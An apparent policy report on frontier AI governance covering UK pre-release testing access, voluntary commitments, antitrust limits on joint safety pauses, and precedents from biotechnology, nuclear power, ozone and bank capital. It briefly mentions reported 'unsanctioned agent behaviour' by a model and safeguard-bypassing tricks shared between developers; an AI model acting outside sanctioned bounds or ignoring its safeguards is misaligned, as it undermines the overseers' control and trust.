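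Governments can know much more about whether developers keep their commitments than they make public. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test models before release. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute the access agreed at the British summit in November 2023. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any that had refused.

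Ministers have since declined to discuss access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their newest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March he gave the same answer to a question about xAI's Grok, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). AISI had tested more than 30 models by April, but that total doesn't show which developers refused access.

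### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

One refusal did become public. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI before release but had given similar American organisations access. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

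AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Anthropic's reasons are much less clear. The company said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", which doesn't explain the restriction. According to tbreak's paraphrase of the launch announcement, Anthropic was also working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

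A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

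It is less certain that the request covered Mythos 5.1. By then both companies had released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) connects the request to those. But a senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which would include Mythos 5.1. Mint reports that Anthropic "appears" to have complied. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the request had caused the decision. None of these accounts includes confirmation from Anthropic.

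Anthropic had reason to be cautious. In June, US export controls had cut foreign users off from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the controls ended on 30 June, but that the company had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, with government approval, and was still coordinating with officials about access for everyone else. Anthropic might well have consulted the US government before sending the next Mythos model abroad. But AISI was able to test OpenAI's Astra at about the same time, so any general policy did not prevent that. American testers may have finished with Astra first. Anthropic was most plausibly following the government's wishes, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure.

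It is also hard to name a promise that Anthropic clearly broke. AISI tests models with the developer's consent. The 2023 White House commitments call for outside testing but don't name a British agency. The accord came four weeks after the launch and leaves the choice of auditor open. The closest candidate is the agreement made at the 2023 British summit. The MPs had already found that developers were disregarding it.

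Anthropic did not reject all outside scrutiny. On 9 September it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, Semafor reported. But when a company can choose its examiner, and one that published an unflattering report is not given access to the next model, outsiders have no good way to rule out a connection. AISI had recently published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, though there is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic's decision.

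The White House reversed its position in October after Narayan lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report that LBC relays. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK". The reversal depended on a minister's persuasion, and AISI could lose access again just as informally. The episode also makes it harder to simply prefer government over companies, because the obstacle here was probably a government.

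### The defence of voluntary rules

Wang and colleagues criticise the 2023 commitments but see advantages in voluntary measures. Companies can try different ways of reaching a goal without organising everything around legal risk, and can follow one approach in countries with different laws. Defenders can also point to speed, expertise and the chance to test a practice before a legislature requires it.

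Voluntary rules are quick to sign. The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, while Congress was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act five months after its introduction. Carrying out voluntary rules takes longer. Seventeen months after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, public documents supported only about half of the indicators.

If developers understand their own systems better than officials do, that is a good reason to involve them in writing technical rules, but a weaker reason to rely on them to carry the rules out. In the 2023 scores, every company met the indicators for reporting capabilities and for joining a forum, both of which take little effort. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme against insider threats, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Some of the gap in security may be due to companies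 keeping their measures secret, but secrecy can't explain the lack of public education.

Voluntary commitments have a better record on practices that later became law. Safety frameworks began as company policies. Companies then promised at Seoul to publish them, and California now requires them of large developers. Lawmakers could draw on documents that companies had already written and used. This history supports using voluntary commitments as a trial period for regulation, which is roughly how the 2023 signatories described them. It offers less support for the accord if the accord replaces legislation, and Trump has rejected calls for coordinated regulation.

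The promises made so far carry no penalty for cheating, which the pledge in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' simulations needed in order to work. These promises also give companies very little assurance that their rivals will cooperate, which a stag hunt requires. The accord's auditors could provide more of that assurance, but only if the companies let their rivals and the public read the findings.

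## Can competing companies lawfully agree on limits?

The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet and set safety standards together. Five of them build rival AI models, and American courts treat agreements between rivals with suspicion. Under current law, the companies can probably share technical warnings and test methods, but they probably cannot agree to slow down unless the government authorises or orders it. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of agreement between AI developers.

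### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A court first asks whether the companies agreed. Anthropic made no agreement when it delayed its next model on its own in November. Similar behaviour by several companies is not an agreement by itself, but an informal understanding can be. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If a rival had responded by pausing, a plaintiff could have argued that the offer and the response amounted to an agreement.

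If there was an agreement, the court chooses how to judge it. Some kinds are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without hearing the companies' reasons. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output this way, because they almost always harm buyers. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They have sometimes applied this rule even to limits on output, for example in sport, where teams cannot offer a contest without common rules.

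Safety has been a weak defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended a rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would produce shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their industry.

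The ruling leaves room for some safety arguments. If a shared test helps customers compare products, it improves competition, and a court can count that as a benefit. But the claim that developers will release dangerous models if they compete freely is much closer to the engineers' argument. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that courts might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were not party to any transaction. Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, doesn't think a company's lawyers should count on that leniency.

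The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases over an agreement between competitors, and the department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases and can recover three times their losses.

### From shared warnings to a joint slowdown

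An agreement to share vulnerability data carries the least legal risk. Suppose a developer discovers a trick that makes its model ignore its safeguards, and it warns rivals whose models may have the same flaw. The warning is technical and reveals nothing about prices or launch dates. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an information-sharing arrangement since March 2025, though few details are public. The legal risk rises if the exchange exposes commercial plans. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might learn commercially sensitive information from it.

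Common test methods carry a little more risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies could still sell a model that did badly, so the exercise did not limit output. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a shared test and uphold it, unless the companies had designed it to make newcomers fail.

If four developers adopt a common release standard by promising each other not to release any model that fails a certain test, each gives up some of its freedom to decide what to sell. Their legal case would be stronger if an open standards body had written the test and each company decided for itself whether to follow it. Even then, rivals can misuse a standard. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code.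 In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law.

A joint slowdown is the riskiest of the four. The most developed proposal comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who suggested in 2023 that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause work on any that fail. Other developers would then be told and would pause work on similar models until adequate safeguards were in place. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

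- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause, the companies have an argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a contract with each other, a court could well treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering their reasons.

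If several developers promised each other the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try, the same problem would arise, because an agreement to limit development can count as a limit on output.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, also help to prove an illegal agreement. This matters most if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because solving one takes penalties. In a stag hunt, independent reports on what every developer is doing might be enough. Each company could then decide alone whether to pause, which is legally much safer.

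### The same agreements under EU law

Article 101 of the EU treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". But it allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies.

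Sharing vulnerability data should be low-risk for the same reason as in the United States, as long as the companies keep commercial plans out of it. EU rules are also favourable to joint work on tests, because they treat research cooperation as likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a release standard is generally acceptable if anyone can take part in writing it and companies remain free to ignore it. A binding standard would usually have to meet the four conditions. In an encouraging precedent from 2000, the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, counting the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings to customers. That reasoning gives AI developers more room to defend a safety agreement than the American engineers had, though they would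 find it harder to measure the disasters they had prevented.

Article 101 explicitly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, as a joint slowdown would, unless they meet the four conditions. Developers could argue that theirs did, but they would have to prove it. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that an agreement among Irish beef processors to cut capacity had the object of restricting competition, even though it was meant to rescue an industry in crisis. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they don't obstruct new or growing competitors. He distinguishes these from coordination that limits output or protects incumbents. He also notes that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models, so companies would still have to agree among themselves on how fast to develop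 them.

### How the state can make cooperation lawful

A president's encouragement does not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of and tacitly approved their price-fixing, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House accord therefore gives its signatories little legal protection for the standards they write together. They have six better options in the United States.

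| Route | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Protection against private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Unlikely | None, though judges may find it persuasive |
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department approved | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Lower damages |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Perhaps, but untested | A defence in court |
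| Statutory exemption | Depends on the wording | Usually full, within its terms |
| Direct mandate | Yes | No agreement to sue over |

In **agency guidance**, officials tell companies how they will apply existing law. The usual model is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the agencies' view that sharing technical information about cyber threats is "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition". The agencies contrasted this with sharing prices or output plans, so the same reasoning would not protect an agreement to slow development.

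Guidance is also easy to withdraw. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", such as one for partners with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier developers.

The agencies are working on a replacement, according to a July report in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, officials were also considering guidance specifically on AI safety. There was no public sign of either by early December. On 17 November, the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still saying that the agencies should provide guidance.

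In a **business review letter**, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific arrangement they have proposed. This suits a shared testing programme whose details the companies already know, but is less useful for urgent cooperation that they cannot describe in advance. The letter does not prevent the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs from suing.

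The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a research joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount. Joint safety tests would probably qualify if the companies have a contract. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a participant's products, so it doesn't cover a joint slowdown and probably doesn't cover a binding release standard. It also protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

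The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the government used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Those suppliers were trying to get more goods to the people who needed them, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to produce less. The Act's broad definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to slow AI development to prevent cyberattacks might qualify, but the president would have to be willing to sponsor it.

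**A statutory exemption** from antitrust law can be as broad as Congress chooses. In 2015, a year after the agencies issued their statement, Congress exempted companies that share information about cyber threats. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would do something similar for frontier AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) cites threats such as the theft of American models and distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that they qualified. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal.

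These examples concern foreign adversaries, so the bill might not help companies that wanted to pause because they could not control their own models. Latta's proposal in the House, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, came closer to covering them. It would also have exempted exchanges made exclusively to coordinate strategies for reducing AI security risks through delay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill at the start of December.

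**A direct mandate** removes the need for companies to agree with each other. If a statute orders every developer to stop at a certain capability threshold, a company that stops is obeying the law, not conspiring with competitors. Companies can also lobby for such a law together, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint requests for legislation. But a mandate protects only the conduct it requires. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require safety tests and outside reviews, and would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that posed a severe near-term risk. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft has no general pause, so companies that wanted one would still have to agree on it and face the same antitrust risk.

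### The dispute over an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival developers could coordinate a slower pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, however, describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded within days. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in a legal briefing on Mondaq. He worried that the companies wanted both barriers to keep newcomers out and permission to work together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. He does not oppose all cooperation, since he voted in 2024 to keep the old guidelines.

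Ferguson is right that combining a mandate with an exemption could be worse for newcomers than either alone. However, a mandate would make much of the exemption unnecessary, so a company might sincerely want the exemption as a stopgap until Congress acts. An exemption that expired when a federal law took effect would fit that purpose and be easier to defend than a permanent one.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Such a meeting is a sensible first step toward a business review letter, but it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

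Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to hold Woodward's job, said that antitrust law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" and that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

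*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) responds that legal uncertainty deters companies even from cooperation that a court would eventually allow. It cites the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, and suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Anthropic has also asked the government for clearer rules. This evidence is fairly weak. The companies still ran the tests, and they share information through the Frontier Model Forum, so the uncertainty seems to have limited their cooperation without preventing it. Guidance would be an easy way to reduce that uncertainty, and most of the Chamber's experts wanted it or thought it could help, while rejecting an exemption.

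Kanter's assurance about legitimate collaboration doesn't settle whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and guidance could not protect the companies involved from private lawsuits. People who reject an exemption are in effect saying that companies should not decide among themselves how fast to develop AI. One of the Chamber's experts called for the government to regulate in advance instead. That proposal is more convincing if Congress is likely to act before a slowdown is needed.

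### A safe harbour in exchange for open models

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a safe harbour from antitrust liability for developers that cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation. In return, developers that used it would have to release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

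The institute is mainly worried about China. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American models. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

The trade also offers an answer to Ferguson. To get permission to cooperate, the leading companies would have to give start-ups something they could use to compete. A start-up could build on a recent American model without paying to train it. This would help companies that sell AI products more than those trying to train their own frontier models.

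Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, even if the evaluators missed a dangerous ability. A fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators to approve each model on time. The institute accepts that the models must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and that the range of models meeting all three requirements may be narrow.

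Requiring open models could also discourage companies that should take part. A developer that thought its models too dangerous to publish would have to give up the legal protection, even if it had the most useful warnings to share. Congress could avoid this by protecting the exchange of vulnerability data unconditionally and requiring open models only from companies that want permission to cooperate further.

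## How were rules for other powerful technologies negotiated?

Like frontier AI developers, rivals in other fields have wanted a common limit and struggled to impose one on each other. Biologists faced a version of this problem with genetic engineering in the 1970s, American utilities after a nuclear accident in 1979, chemical companies over the ozone layer, and banks over how much of their owners' money they had to put at risk. All four groups ended up with rules that lasted for years. But the people who began the talks usually left someone out, and much of the later history concerns how they dealt with the outsiders.

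### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, biologists had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of their colleagues worried about what an altered strain might do if it escaped. They took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked for help from Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off similar work.

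*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a 1974 letter in the journal Science by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They could not punish anyone, but laboratories everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It helped that the pause was narrow and that nobody yet had a product to sell.

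In February 1975, about 150 scientists (134 according to Time's *Doomsday*) met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that rose with the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The participants also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous for any existing facility, including cloning toxin genes and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

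Most of the people who shaped these rules were molecular biologists. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, later regretted this. He wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the drafters had especially lacked experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. The public had no vote at Asilomar. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing before he issued the NIH guidelines on 23 June 1976, and many scientists resented it.

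He did not think he could wait any longer. By the spring of 1976, little more than a year after the conference, the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", he recalled, and several towns were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves. The voluntary restraint that had worked so well in 1974 was weakening before anyone had found it unnecessary.

NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, explains that they originally bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grant-holders. Companies that took no federal money could ignore them, though most companies chose to comply. Two environmental groups, NRDC and EDF, petitioned for regulations that would also cover private corporations, and a committee of federal agencies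 concluded in 1977 that this would require a new law. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, but scientists campaigned against them and none reached a floor vote in either chamber.

Officials found a partial substitute in patent policy. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government paper, notes that the government could process companies' patent applications faster if the companies certified that they followed the guidelines.

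Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap within its own borders. Harvard planned to build a special laboratory there for the riskier experiments. In July 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on such work, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and set up a citizens' board to study the issue. Cambridge Day reports that its seven members included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had experience in biological research. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

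The council voted 9 to 0 on 7 February 1977 to make the recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever funded them. It banned the most hazardous category, created a committee that could visit laboratories, set a fine of $200 a day and allowed the health commissioner to close a facility. (It is an exception to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the proposed legal controls became law.) The council revived the citizens' board in 1980 to consider commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, set up in Cambridge soon afterwards, so the stricter local law evidently did not drive the industry away.

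The national rules loosened as evidence of safety grew, but the first revision was slow. Within six months, Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed changing, but NIH had not written a procedure for changing them, and the new version took effect only in January 1979. Later changes came faster. In 1981, NIH exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. The following year, its advisory committee considered making the guidelines a voluntary code but voted 17–3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

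Scientists organised a pause and then relaxed the rules in an orderly way, but the feared hazards turned out to be minimal, so the rules were never tested against a serious danger.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In response, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, in line with the advice of a panel that President Carter had appointed (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there were no outsiders to undercut the members.

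INPO inspects and grades plants but doesn't license them or ban anything. Its members' chief executives hear one another's grades, as Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes. A poor grade embarrasses a utility in front of the few people whose opinion its chief executive is likely to care about. In 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

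The members accepted this because one bad operator could ruin them all, the idea behind the title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of INPO that draws on well over a hundred interviews. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill made the same point about the oil industry. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes its view that an industry's reputation may depend on "its lowest-performing members". Insurance links the nuclear operators more directly. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. If an accident exceeds a plant's own liability cover, federal law makes every reactor owner contribute to the compensation.

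In terms of the two-company game, each utility had a strong interest in joint care and little to gain from speed. Most were regional monopolies, so a utility could share a safety lesson without losing business to the utility that received it. Companies that sell competing AI models could lose customers to a rival by sharing such lessons.

Peer pressure still had limits, as events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a confidential history of the plant to the board of its operator, Philadelphia Electric. The letter is public because the company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded it to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

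Pate traced the trouble to December 1984, when INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. A year later INPO gave Peach Bottom the lowest possible grade, and Pate wrote a special letter because management had been so defensive. The grade improved by one step in late 1986. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Interviewees in the company's own investigation alleged that there had been video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and that everyone in it had once been asleep.

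The company kept resisting after the shutdown. INPO returned in September 1987, found many of the same problems and again gave the lowest grade. According to Pate, the chief executive asked the inspectors why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

INPO identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company fix it. The NRC could stop the plant from earning money, and it did not allow a restart until 1989. The closure cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Most of the money went on replacement power and changes to the plant, so losing permission to operate cost the company far more than the fine.

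However, the regulator was slow. It had criticised the management in June 1986, and its chairman had met the chief executive privately that November. INPO's criticism did have some effect once it became public. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, days after forwarding Pate's letter, and the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019) connects the two events. If INPO had published its grades from the start, the pressure might have come sooner, but plants might also have been less open with its inspectors.

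INPO and the NRC still made mistakes afterwards. Both missed a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, until workers discovered it in 2002.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. American regulators banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. A few other countries took similar steps, but most did not, so American companies faced a limit that many of their foreign competitors did not. In 1980 American producers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further rules at home.

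The Alliance changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFC production. DuPont, the world's largest producer, also backed international controls. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole the year before, and a lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing the American government towards tighter domestic rules. If limits were coming anyway, DuPont was better off with international ones, which would also bind its European rivals. It was also well placed to sell substitutes, but these would cost more than CFCs and needed limits on CFCs to create a market for them.

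All of these motives favored the same course, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. DuPont resisted a complete phase-out until March 1988, when new measurements showed ozone losses well beyond Antarctica. It then promised to stop making CFCs. Commercial interest seems to explain its support for a common limit better than it explains the timing of that promise.

Governments ran the negotiations under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). A framework treaty of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Few developing countries had played much part in the early talks. Developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years to comply.

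The negotiators dealt with countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and industrial countries could no longer subtract such exports when calculating their consumption, according to the copy of the treaty in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). Consumption was normally production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes, imported nothing and exported 30 counted as having consumed 70. If the 30 tonnes went to a non-party, the country now counted as having consumed all 100, and had to cut its own use to stay within its limit.

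A producer therefore gained little by moving to a country outside the treaty, because it would lose its customers in member countries. Despite the threat of exclusion, China and India held back, arguing that rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay for the replacements. In 1990 the parties created a fund, with contributions from industrial countries, to cover the extra costs of compliance in poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both the trade measures and the fund had been agreed by then, so we can't tell from the timing which one persuaded them.

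The treaty also included a process for tightening its limits. Starting in 1990, its parties had to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The last panel drew on industry engineers, who knew which substitutes worked. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996.

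The treaty's formal verification was weaker. Governments report their own production and trade, and no international inspector visits the factories. But anyone with the right instruments can sample the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Sampling the air didn't require the consent of any company or government, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for AI.

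By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

### Bank capital

The Basel Accord of 1988 dealt more directly with fair competition than any of the other three. A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners stand to lose. It absorbs losses before depositors suffer but is expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do.

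Suppose two banks each lend $100 million, depositors want 5 percent a year and shareholders want 15 percent (the figures are invented). The cautious bank funds its loans with $8 million of capital and $92 million of deposits, which costs it $5.8 million a year. The other bank uses $3 million of capital and $97 million of deposits, which costs it $5.3 million. It can therefore charge half a percentage point less on every loan, but losses of more than $3 million in a year would make it insolvent.

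Each government wanted the world's banks to be sound but also wanted its own banks to beat foreign ones. Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper* describes the result, in another scholar's phrase, as "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation".

The push for a common rule came from the United States. After several countries failed to repay their debts in the early 1980s, Congress told regulators to make American banks hold more capital and to urge other governments to do the same. American banks complained about rivals, especially Japanese ones, that could operate with less capital. In January 1987, American and British regulators announced a joint standard. Banks from other countries might now have to meet it in New York and London, two markets they could hardly avoid. Japan entered the talks that year.

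The wider negotiation took place in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from the Group of Ten industrial countries and Luxembourg. The rest of the world could comment on a draft but had no vote. *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence* (Basel Committee, 1988) records that the committee rejected changes that would have altered the draft's "competitive neutrality". The final text, *International convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (Basel Committee, 1988), set a common minimum level of capital that banks had to reach by the end of 1992.

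The minimum capital was 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted for risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full, home mortgages at 50 percent, short-term loans to other banks at 20 percent, and bonds of industrial countries' governments at zero. A bank with $100 million in each category would have $400 million of assets but $170 million after weighting, so it needed $13.6 million of capital. If it had $12 million, it could raise another $1.6 million from shareholders, or it could sell $20 million of company loans and buy government bonds, which would lower the requirement by $1.6 million.

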